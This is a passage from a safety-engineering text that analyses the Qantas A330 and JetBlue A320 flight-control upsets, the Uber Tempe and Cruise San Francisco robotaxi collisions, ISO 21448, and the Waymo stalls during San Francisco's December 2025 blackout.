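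They had some reason to think so. Northrop Grumman, which made the units, had not listed repeated spikes in its failure modes and effects analysis. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had seen only a few on any one flight. It focused its simulations and tests on the specified behaviour and known kinds of failure, and nobody would test spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless they already suspected that interval was a problem.

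The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the flaw by testing every type of input in each of the filter's modes, especially at the changes between modes. It accepts that this would be a major task for a whole flight control system, but considers it easier to justify for a small change to a critical function. A rough count supports the ATSB. The filter takes 40 samples in 1.6 seconds. If each sample from unit 1 is either correct or a spike of one fixed size, only about 100,000 patterns contain exactly two separate spikes. Even a computer from 1991 could have run all of them through the filter alone. But engineers would still have had to decide that two spikes were worth testing, and the ATSB already knew about the flaw when it made its suggestion.

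The service record only partly supports the original assessment. The ATSB knew of one such pitch-down in 28 million flight hours, or 3.6 per 100 million hours, which is within the limit of one per 10 million hours for a hazardous condition. But a single event is also statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one per 5 million hours, which would exceed the limit. Airbus had also set a stricter target of one per billion hours. At that rate, the chance of seeing even one event in 28 million hours is less than 3%. The original calculation for two failed units may have been correct, but it did not include the way the hazard actually arose.

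### What Airbus and its supplier changed

Within eight days of the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit's air data if a particular fault message appeared. That December, a unit on another Qantas A330 began sending spikes. The crew switched off its air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

The permanent repair was new software that still averages readings 1 and 2 but has no hold. The computers make additional comparisons among the three readings, and if one reading keeps jumping, they reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. In a separate notice, ATSB (2011) states that false data from any one unit no longer affects the calculation. Airbus also reviewed its filters for other measurements and found lesser weaknesses that mattered only when one of the three units was already out of use. It then added such data patterns to the guidance for its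 designers.

Northrop Grumman had a harder job, because nobody knew exactly what had gone wrong in the unit. The unit's processor had apparently attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, so it sent out other measurements as angles of attack. The unit's self-test checked whether values were in range, but did so before the labelling stage, and most of the false values were in range anyway. Northrop Grumman tried comparing expected labels and data with those the unit sent, but this slowed other tasks. It settled for making an existing transmission test more sensitive and stopping all data from the affected half of the unit when the test detected a serious failure.

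The ATSB examined software bugs, broken hardware, temperature, vibration and radio interference, and judged each an unlikely trigger. It could not confirm or rule out that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip. In 2025, Airbus suspected such a particle of triggering another pitch-down.

### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. It lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These facts come from the NTSB's preliminary report, released on 29 January 2026 and reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site for accident records.

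The suspected cause was an elevator and aileron computer, or ELAC. The A320 has two ELACs, which control the elevators, the ailerons (the surfaces that roll the aircraft) and the stabilizer trim, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer*. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports that JetBlue told the FAA that flight data pointed to ELAC 2 and that the autopilot had stayed on. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French investigation bureau (BEA), adds that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened while control was switching between the ELACs. The BEA describes this information as preliminary. If it is right, the failure again occurred during a switch, this time between computers rather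 than between modes of a filter.

The NTSB reports that a preliminary assessment by Airbus identified a concern with the ELAC's software design as "a possible contributing factor". It does not mention radiation. Investigators have examined the ELACs at Thales, which made them, and sent other components to their manufacturers. The NTSB's record still described the investigation as ongoing in late August 2026.

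The radiation explanation comes from Airbus. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reports that Airbus found a recent version of the ELAC software, L104, to be susceptible to particle strikes. On 28 November 2025, Airbus told airlines to return affected aircraft to the previous version, L103+, and European and US regulators made the change compulsory the same day. About 6,000 A320-family aircraft potentially needed different software or a different computer. The work went quickly, and Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* quotes Airbus as saying that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed modification.

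*Flying* attributes the malfunction to possible "intense solar radiation", and critics have objected that no solar flare was under way on 30 October. This is a good objection to a solar storm as the cause but a weaker one to a particle strike, because cosmic rays from outside the solar system reach the atmosphere all the time. The ATSB made the same point about the 2008 event, when particle levels were also ordinary. The absence of a flare strengthens the case for grounding aircraft until they had been changed, because every flight with L104 would have been exposed, not only those during solar storms.

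A particle strike is still hard to prove because it can change a value in memory without damaging anything, and the evidence disappears when the computer overwrites the value or restarts. The Qantas unit behaved normally after someone switched it off and on again. Engineers can fire particles at a suspect chip to see whether it produces the same symptoms, but the ATSB found this impracticable for the Qantas units. A few years without an event on L103+ would not settle the matter either, because L104 had only one known event.

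### Single-event upsets and the defences against them

A single-event upset occurs when a single particle flips a stored bit from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. In eight-bit binary, an angle of attack of 2 degrees is 00000010. Flipping the last bit gives 3 degrees, which might do no harm. Flipping the bit worth 32 gives 34 degrees, which would look like a severe stall.

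Satellites often carry chips hardened against radiation, but Daniels explains that these are too large, heavy and slow for airliners and use too much power. Airliners typically use error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits beside the data. The simplest check bit, a parity bit, records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. If one bit flips, the count no longer matches the parity bit, but the computer cannot tell which bit changed. A Hamming code uses several parity bits, each covering a different, overlapping group of data bits. The combination of failed checks identifies the flipped bit, and the computer flips it back. The processors in both Qantas units that sent spikes lacked this protection, while units made after 2002 had it. Error-correcting memory does not protect bits in the processor's registers and cache.

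The main defence is therefore redundancy with a vote. Suppose three channels each calculate an angle of attack of 2 degrees, and an upset turns the second channel's answer into 34. The voter receives 2, 34 and 2, and passes on 2 because two channels agree. Taking the median gives the same answer, whereas the average would be 12.7. Healthy channels seldom agree exactly, because they sample their sensors at different moments, so designers have to decide how large a disagreement to tolerate and for how long. The Qantas filter shows how a reasonable choice of waiting time can let bad data through.

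Now suppose all three channels are correct and the voter passes on 2, but the computer stores that result in a single memory location before sending it to the elevators. An upset there changes the 2 to 34, and the elevators respond to 34.

If, for illustration, each channel has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful upset in a given hour, and upsets are independent, the chance that two of the three are corrupted in the same hour is about 3 in 10 billion. If the single stored result is as vulnerable as a whole channel, the chance of a false command returns to 1 in 100,000. One memory location is a far smaller target than a channel, but even at a thousandth of the risk it would contribute about 30 times as much as the double failure.

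Designers can protect the result by voting as close to the control surface as possible, or by measuring where the surface has moved. The A330's monitoring channels measure the surface's position, but they wait for a short confirmation period before declaring a fault. Designers can also store critical values more than once. Daniels worked on the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of every critical value. One copy had all its bits inverted, so the copies would still disagree if a fault wrote the same pattern over all three. When one copy was wrong, the software restored it from the others and counted the corruption. Daniels does not know the totals but suspects that upsets are quite common at cruising altitude.

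Daniels summarises industry guidance that lists many smaller measures, such as repeating a calculation, filtering input data, and using a watchdog timer, which resets a computer that stops responding. European regulators had already issued guidance on particle strikes in 2018, and he is surprised that a software update led to an upset so soon after its release. He suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software lacked protection such as triple copies of critical data. He calls this a guess, since Airbus has published no further details. His explanation would account for how changing only the software could make the same hardware more vulnerable to radiation, because a new calculation outside the vote has the same weakness as the single stored result in the example.

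## Two robotaxi-era collisions: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

The Qantas pitch-downs began with a unit that sent false data, but self-driving cars can do harm even when their sensors and computers are working normally. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Investigators found no hardware failure that contributed to either collision.

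### Tempe: a pedestrian without a past

The woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted its Volvo XC90 with eight radars, eleven cameras, a lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) and its own driving software. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and kept detecting her until the car hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

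| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, but not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
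| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from a typical goal for its class and from its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. For example, it expected a vehicle to continue along its lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's history and treated it as new. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and assumed that they would stay where they were.

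The woman kept walking across the road while the classifications changed, and a simple projection from her earlier positions would probably have put her in front of the car. A designer could still have a reason for discarding those positions, since a sudden change from vehicle to bicycle may mean that the sensors have confused two objects. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. The NTSB says the design did not account for jaywalkers.

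### The one-second delay

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software identified an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently, so it had programmed the software to hold off emergency braking for one second or until the human operator in the driver's seat took over. During that time, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator received no alert when the wait began.

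After the one-second delay, the software braked firmly only if it could still avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the wait began and less than 4 metres away when it ended. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. Brakes take time to build up force, and with a lag of 0.3 seconds the car would have reached her path at just under 20 mph. She might have walked clear by then.

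A better prediction could have prevented the emergency. The car was about 50 metres away when the lidar first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Within Uber's own limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, not counting any brake lag.

The wait, much like the 1.2-second hold in the Airbus filter, was meant to stop false data from causing a violent movement. In both designs, engineers had to balance false alarms against slow or wrong responses to real events, and Uber handled this tradeoff by relying on the operator.

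### The safeguards that were missing

The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no way to prioritize their commands if both tried to brake.

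Both were real problems with neighbouring systems, but switching one system off also removed a safeguard that did not depend on Uber's classifications. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The results may be somewhat optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about 44 mph, slightly above the 43 mph design limit of Volvo's pedestrian function. Even so, braking 1.4 seconds before impact, as Volvo's system did in the simulation, would have had a large advantage over braking 0.2 seconds before.

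The operator, the last remaining safeguard, looked down six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device, and that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

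Uber relied on its operator to catch failures, as Boeing had relied on the 737 MAX pilots. The pilots faced many warnings at once, while Uber's operator got none until it was too late. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or slow the car. But a safety analysis has to consider how attentive people remain after dozens of uneventful trips.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the problem for this crossing, but much weaker evidence about other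 situations, because its engineers already knew what had happened in this one.

### San Francisco: the second movement

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct the other collision and filed Exponent's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

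The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it reached the pedestrian. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About 0.05 seconds later it started moving again, and it dragged her roughly 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph before its final stop.

Cruise's software selected the car's response to a collision partly by where the car had been hit. It should have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact like this one, but it could pull over after a side impact that it rated as less severe. It located the impact using the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. By then the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidars, which could detect only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over to the outermost lane.

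The car was already in that lane and should have stayed there, but Cruise's map mislabelled the lane's edge. The software therefore rejected the spot and looked for another further on.

The car stopped dragging her only because a check for wheel malfunctions happened to detect a mismatch. Her body resisted the car's movement, and one rear wheel began to turn differently from the others, so the software stopped the car. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres), according to Koopman (2024) in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. On the Qantas flight, too, a monitor had limited the harm by responding to something other than the real problem.

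Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. However, the map contained a wrong label, which is a fault by the usual definition. With a correct label, the car would probably have stayed where it was on this street, but the same misjudged impact in an inner lane could still have led it to move. Koopman argues that map errors are inevitable, so the rest of the system has to tolerate them.

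### Was the first impact avoidable?

Exponent and Koopman differ in emphasis on whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Yet it also calculates that the car would have missed her if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to request braking in time, which seems to contradict Exponent's conclusion.

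Exponent is more convincing about human drivers. At night, people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard, and stopping from that speed takes about another second, so most drivers would have hit her too. But Exponent also says an alert driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

Cruise's software had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, not what would happen if they hit each other. Its tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her, which Koopman describes as "forgetting" a pedestrian. The comparison with Tempe is fair, although Uber's software discarded tracking history by design, while Cruise's could not keep track of a tumbling body. In both cases, information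 that would have helped had been available a second or two earlier.

### When the fallback is the hazard

Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Engineers usually treat such a manoeuvre as the end of a hazardous sequence. A fault tree would probably list it as a protection, and an analyst might ask only how it could fail to happen. In San Francisco the car pulled over as intended, but it had already stopped with a woman underneath it, and staying still would have been much safer for her.

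This hazard fits better in STPA's list of unsafe control actions. An analyst would write "the car pulls over after a collision" and ask when that would be dangerous. A fairly obvious answer is when a person is under the car, but it is less obvious that the software would misclassify the impact as coming from the side.

Cruise had sensible reasons for wanting its cars to move. A stationary car can cause another crash or block an ambulance, and San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing traffic and emergency crews. The blackout of December 2025 later showed the problems that stalled fleets cause. But dragging someone is much worse than blocking a lane until a remote worker has checked the cameras. If it is 1,000 times as bad, to take an illustrative figure, moving off is justified only when the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 1,000. This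 car had classified something directly ahead as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before it hit her, so it had no good basis for so low an estimate.

Koopman would have required at least the approval of remote staff before the car moved again. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, and by then the car was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have done very little harm on a city street at night. On a fast road, where a stopped car is in more danger, moving without approval could be safer.

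Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered 950 copies of its driving system because the software could wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary after the 2 October collision. The update removed the hazard in similar collisions but still allowed cars to pull over after others.

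### ISO 21448

The standard for harm of this kind is ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in June 2022. It complements ISO 26262, the car-electronics standard with the controllability classes. ISO 26262 deals with faults that stop a function from working as intended, and is based on the assumption that the function is otherwise safe. ISO 21448 does not rely on that assumption. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies.

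A functional insufficiency can take two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a wrong or missing requirement, such as a cruise control rule that leaves too small a gap to the car in front. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. Either can lie dormant for years, leading to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition activates it, as the ferry's motion did with the rental cars' anti-theft devices.

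The table applies these terms to the two collisions. The classification is an interpretation, since neither investigation used ISO 21448 to organise its findings.

| | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency of specification | Discarding history after each reclassification; waiting one second before emergency braking | Pulling over after an apparent side impact without checking under the car |
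| Performance insufficiency | Unstable classification of a person pushing a bicycle | Poor tracking of a tumbling person close to the bumper |
| Triggering condition | A woman walking a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk | A pedestrian lying in front of the car with one leg raised to the side |
| Hazardous behaviour | Driving on at about 44 mph and braking too late | Moving off with a person underneath |

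The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by people. An inattentive driver makes the software's mistake harder to control without causing it, which ISO calls indirect misuse. Uber's operator fits this description well. An analyst applying the standard to Tempe would therefore look for a second insufficiency in whatever was supposed to detect that she had stopped watching. Uber had a camera pointing at her, but nothing in the car acted on the images during the drive. ISO 21448 did not exist in 2018 and applies to production vehicles, so it could not have bound Uber's test car.

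The 2022 first edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is still current. A second edition is at an early stage, and ISO's project entry lists 3 July 2026 as the start of work on a working draft.

### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, based on whether engineers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. Known, safe scenarios include the ordinary traffic that the car has handled in tests. Known, hazardous scenarios are problems that the engineers have found but not yet solved. Unknown scenarios are likewise either safe or hazardous. The aim is to make both hazardous areas small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

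Engineers reduce the number of known hazardous scenarios mainly by analysis and redesign. They look for limits in the sensors and planning software, work out what conditions could trigger them, and test the car in those conditions. If the car behaves dangerously, they can improve the design, restrict where or when the function operates, or hand control to a person. Uber's decision after the crash to retain tracking history was a design improvement. Once tests show that the change works, the scenario counts as known and safe.

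Engineers search for unknown hazardous scenarios by driving long distances and running simulations in which they vary many conditions. Once they find a scenario, they can deal with it like the known ones. For the remaining risk, they set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, based on traffic statistics. They also set a validation target, such as a given number of hours of endurance driving without hazardous behaviour, as evidence that the car meets the criterion. For very rare harm, the necessary run becomes impractically long.

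The two collisions probably belong in different areas. Tempe was closer to a known, hazardous scenario that Uber had left to the operator. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and the NTSB says Uber failed to manage the "anticipated" risk of its software's limitations, including its handling of such crossings. The San Francisco scenario seems to have been unknown, at least to the people who wrote the rules for pulling over. According to Koopman, Cruise staff later used terms such as "insane hypothetical" to describe tracking a pedestrian through such an impact.

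Because of this difference, different measures could have helped in each case. More test driving would have done little to prevent the Tempe collision, since Uber's fleet had already travelled the route about 50,000 times. Uber needed to act on a limitation that it could already have identified. Cruise needed a better search for unfamiliar scenarios, or a fallback rule cautious enough to work even if the search missed this one.

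### Can anyone measure the unknown area?

Nobody can measure the diagram's unknown hazardous area, because an engineer cannot count the scenarios missing from a list. The areas also have no natural size, since an analyst could record a pedestrian on the ground as one scenario or as hundreds, depending on the pedestrian's position and clothing and on the light. A drawing in which the unknown hazardous area shrinks each year can therefore suggest progress that nobody has demonstrated. Poddey and colleagues similarly argue that no list of a street's relevant characteristics can be complete.

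Defenders of the method can reply that engineers need to know only how often the car still meets something new and dangerous, and that they can estimate this from experience. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unusual events, analysts sort them into types, and 200 of those types have occurred exactly once. The standard Good-Turing estimate, which doesn't require knowing how many types remain unseen, puts the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type at 200 in 10,000, or 2%. If that figure falls to 0.2% as the fleet keeps driving, new types are becoming rarer among unusual events.

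The estimate is a good reply to the claim that the unknown area cannot be measured at all, but it covers only how often new types of event appear, not how much harm they do. It also depends on how finely the analysts sort events. It applies only while conditions stay much the same, so a new city or a major software update can make it obsolete.

Rare hazards are a harder problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 types of dangerous scenario each occur once in 100 million miles. Together they occur once every 100,000 miles, and fixing ten of them lowers that rate by only 1%. A team could fix every hazard it discovered and still encounter new ones at almost the same rate, so a steady stream of repairs is not by itself evidence that few unknown hazards remain.

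The estimate also depends on the car recording events correctly. Cruise's car recorded a side collision, so an automatic count would have misclassified the most serious accident in the company's history, and people had to look at the video to classify it correctly.

Partly for this reason, ISO added a section on the operation phase to the 2022 edition, which lists field monitoring as a way to find incidents after release. Cruise's recall came from this kind of work. The company spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations to find out when the car might wrongly pull over again. It did this only after a woman had been badly hurt, but such searches can help prevent further injuries.

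Field monitoring also needs people to pass on what they know. Remote workers had seen the pedestrian on the car's bonnet and heard the bumps. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate its response, found no sign that the company had spoken to these workers until a review weeks later. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the following morning, yet Cruise did not point it out in its first meetings with regulators. It tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

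The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, looked beyond Cruise's own account. Its investigation drew on two mandatory crash reports involving pedestrians, and it also identified two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. A count limited to collisions could have left out the two public reports. Near misses are usually more common than crashes, and they give engineers a chance to find a hazard before it injures anyone.

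## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Robotaxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, made nearly 1,600 long stops in the affected area. All the cars relied on the same small group of remote workers for help, and the blackout caused many cars to need help at once. Public accounts do not mention broken sensors or computers in the cars. The earlier collisions in Tempe and San Francisco, by contrast, each involved one self-driving car that handled one situation badly.

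### From a substation fire to blocked streets

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes it also requests confirmation from a remote worker that the car can cross safely, and the car waits for the answer. The worker does not drive the car. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, the worker sends advice and the car typically acts on it.

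The timeline below combines the utility's times, as reported by Smart Cities Dive, with two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. One filing is from Waymo (2026). The other is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also includes the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The last entry comes from the mayor's text messages, published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

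| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | The outage peaks at about 130,000 customers; Waymo's own facilities lose power and it starts recalling cars |
| About 5 pm | Requests to remote staff rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
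| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew's route on Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

The cars coped fairly well for the first few hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The sun set just before 5 pm, and nightfall may have added to the rise in requests, although Waymo attributes the rise to the scale of the blackout and its software's caution at fully dark junctions.

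Waymo kept taking passengers for almost an hour after the requests surged. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo representatives told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, and that the company had wanted passengers to finish their trips. Both are understandable reasons to wait, but waiting left more cars on the road when help ran short. Suspending the service did not clear the streets either, because it did not move cars already stalled at junctions.

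### Counting the stalled cars

Waymo at first declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it told the Commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car manually.

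The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were there, so it must have misread the figure of 1,593, which counts stops. Each car stopped about twice on average.

The count is a rough guide to the disruption. Waymo points out that the count includes ordinary waits in heavy traffic, and that some of the cars its crews retrieved had parked out of the way. But it also treats a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one. The city found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and a quarter of them involved more than one car. The city considers its figures too low, because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved,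 while the city had records of at least four such incidents. Waymo's reports give more detail on where and how long each car stopped, but the company has claimed confidentiality for them.

The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. City dispatchers, who were handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual, called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. According to the Transportation Authority, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had slowed the hotline too. The overload that left cars in the road therefore also made it harder for the city to report them.

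Dispatchers had already had trouble with the same hotline on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. The mayor had to text Waymo then as well.

### How a backlog forms

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Cyprus Mail put the fleet at more than 2,500 cars in December 2025. That works out to roughly one assistant for every 36 cars, which may be plenty on an ordinary day.

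An example with invented rates shows how quickly a surge in requests can overwhelm the staff. Suppose each of the 70 assistants handles one request a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the staff can keep up. If 100 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 a minute and reaches 900 after half an hour, which would take the whole staff about 13 minutes to clear even if no more requests came in. If new requests fall back to 60 a minute, the staff can reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute, so delays continue for another hour and a half after the surge ends.

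The real backlog could not have reached 900 cars, because fewer than 900 were in the area. A waiting car also cannot drive on to the next dark signal and make another request. This eventually limits the backlog, but by then much of the fleet is stopped in the road.

Waymo's figures do not fit this simple example very well. If the cars crossed 7,000 dark signals over the 11 hours from noon, they averaged about 11 crossings a minute. Even if half of the crossings took place in one hour and every one needed a request, that would be 58 requests a minute, which the 70 assistants in the example could have handled. The real requests probably took much longer than a minute each, or many came from cars caught in traffic jams. Cars in other cities would also have occupied some of the staff. Waymo's filing does not give the number or length of the requests, so its explanation is plausible but hard to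 check.

Poor organisation may have lengthened the delays. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a bad system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant clears a blocked car to go, it still can't move until somebody deals with the robotaxi in front. Waymo told the March hearing that it now has a system for deciding which problems to handle first, which lends his suggestion some support.

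### Was it the phone network or the rules?

Waymo says its remote staff received far more requests from San Francisco during the blackout. This suggests that the cars had not all lost contact with the staff, since that would have led to fewer requests. Several experts had at first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars off by knocking out mobile coverage, and CBS News later reported this as fact.

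Patchy mobile coverage is harder to rule out. It could have lengthened each request by interrupting video or delaying answers, which would help explain how so few crossings overwhelmed 70 people. Waymo's filing does not discuss coverage. On the public evidence, overload was probably the main cause, and poor coverage may have contributed.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, partly blamed regulators. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that the rules required them to have one. California's 2018 regulations did require a communication link with a remote operator. The link was meant to provide the car's location and status and to let the operator talk with passengers, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle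 Regulations* (2026). A car can have such a link without waiting for permission at a dark signal. Waymo describes the confirmation requests as its own protocol, adopted out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

Riggs makes a stronger argument in Mass Transit, that the cars would have caused less congestion if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check. The safety of doing so depends on how often the remote staff prevent a mistake. If they almost never do, the check adds little safety and can block traffic across a city. But if they stop a dangerous crossing once in every hundred checks, 7,000 unchecked crossings could have included 70 dangerous ones. Waymo must have records that would help to settle this.

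### Why single-car tests miss the problem

When a car stops at a dark signal and its software requests confirmation, the delay depends on how many other cars need help at that moment. Testing one car at one dark signal would properly check the car and the procedure but miss this effect, because an assistant would always be free. The assistant would answer within seconds and the car would cross safely, even if engineers repeated the test thousands of times, in rain and at night.

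Waymo says its confirmation strategy had worked during earlier, smaller outages, and there is little reason to doubt it. But success in small outages can be misleading about larger ones, because a queue can work well for years while demand stays within its capacity and then fail within minutes when demand exceeds it.

The error resembles the one with the two sensors whose failures share a cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 2,500 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average 25 cars need help at once, and the number almost never reaches 70, so an engineer who calculated the staffing from years of normal driving would conclude that 70 assistants were more than enough. Then suppose that a blackout makes 800 of the cars need help 10% of the time. Those 800 account for 80 cars on average and the other 1,700 for another 17, so 97 cars compete for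 the 70 assistants.

The remote staff were hundreds or thousands of miles from the fire and presumably had power, but the blackout still affected them through the cars' requests. It also caused congestion that hindered anyone sent to retrieve a car, and increased the workload of the firefighters who ended up moving some of the cars themselves. A fault tree that treated remote help, retrieval crews and first responders as independent safeguards would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing all three.

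To reveal the problem, a test has to involve the whole fleet, or a realistic simulation of it, and the people who support it. Engineers could replay a day of traffic with a third of the signals dark and see when the support staff's answers begin to slow down. They could also run the simulation with half the staff missing, or with no mobile network.

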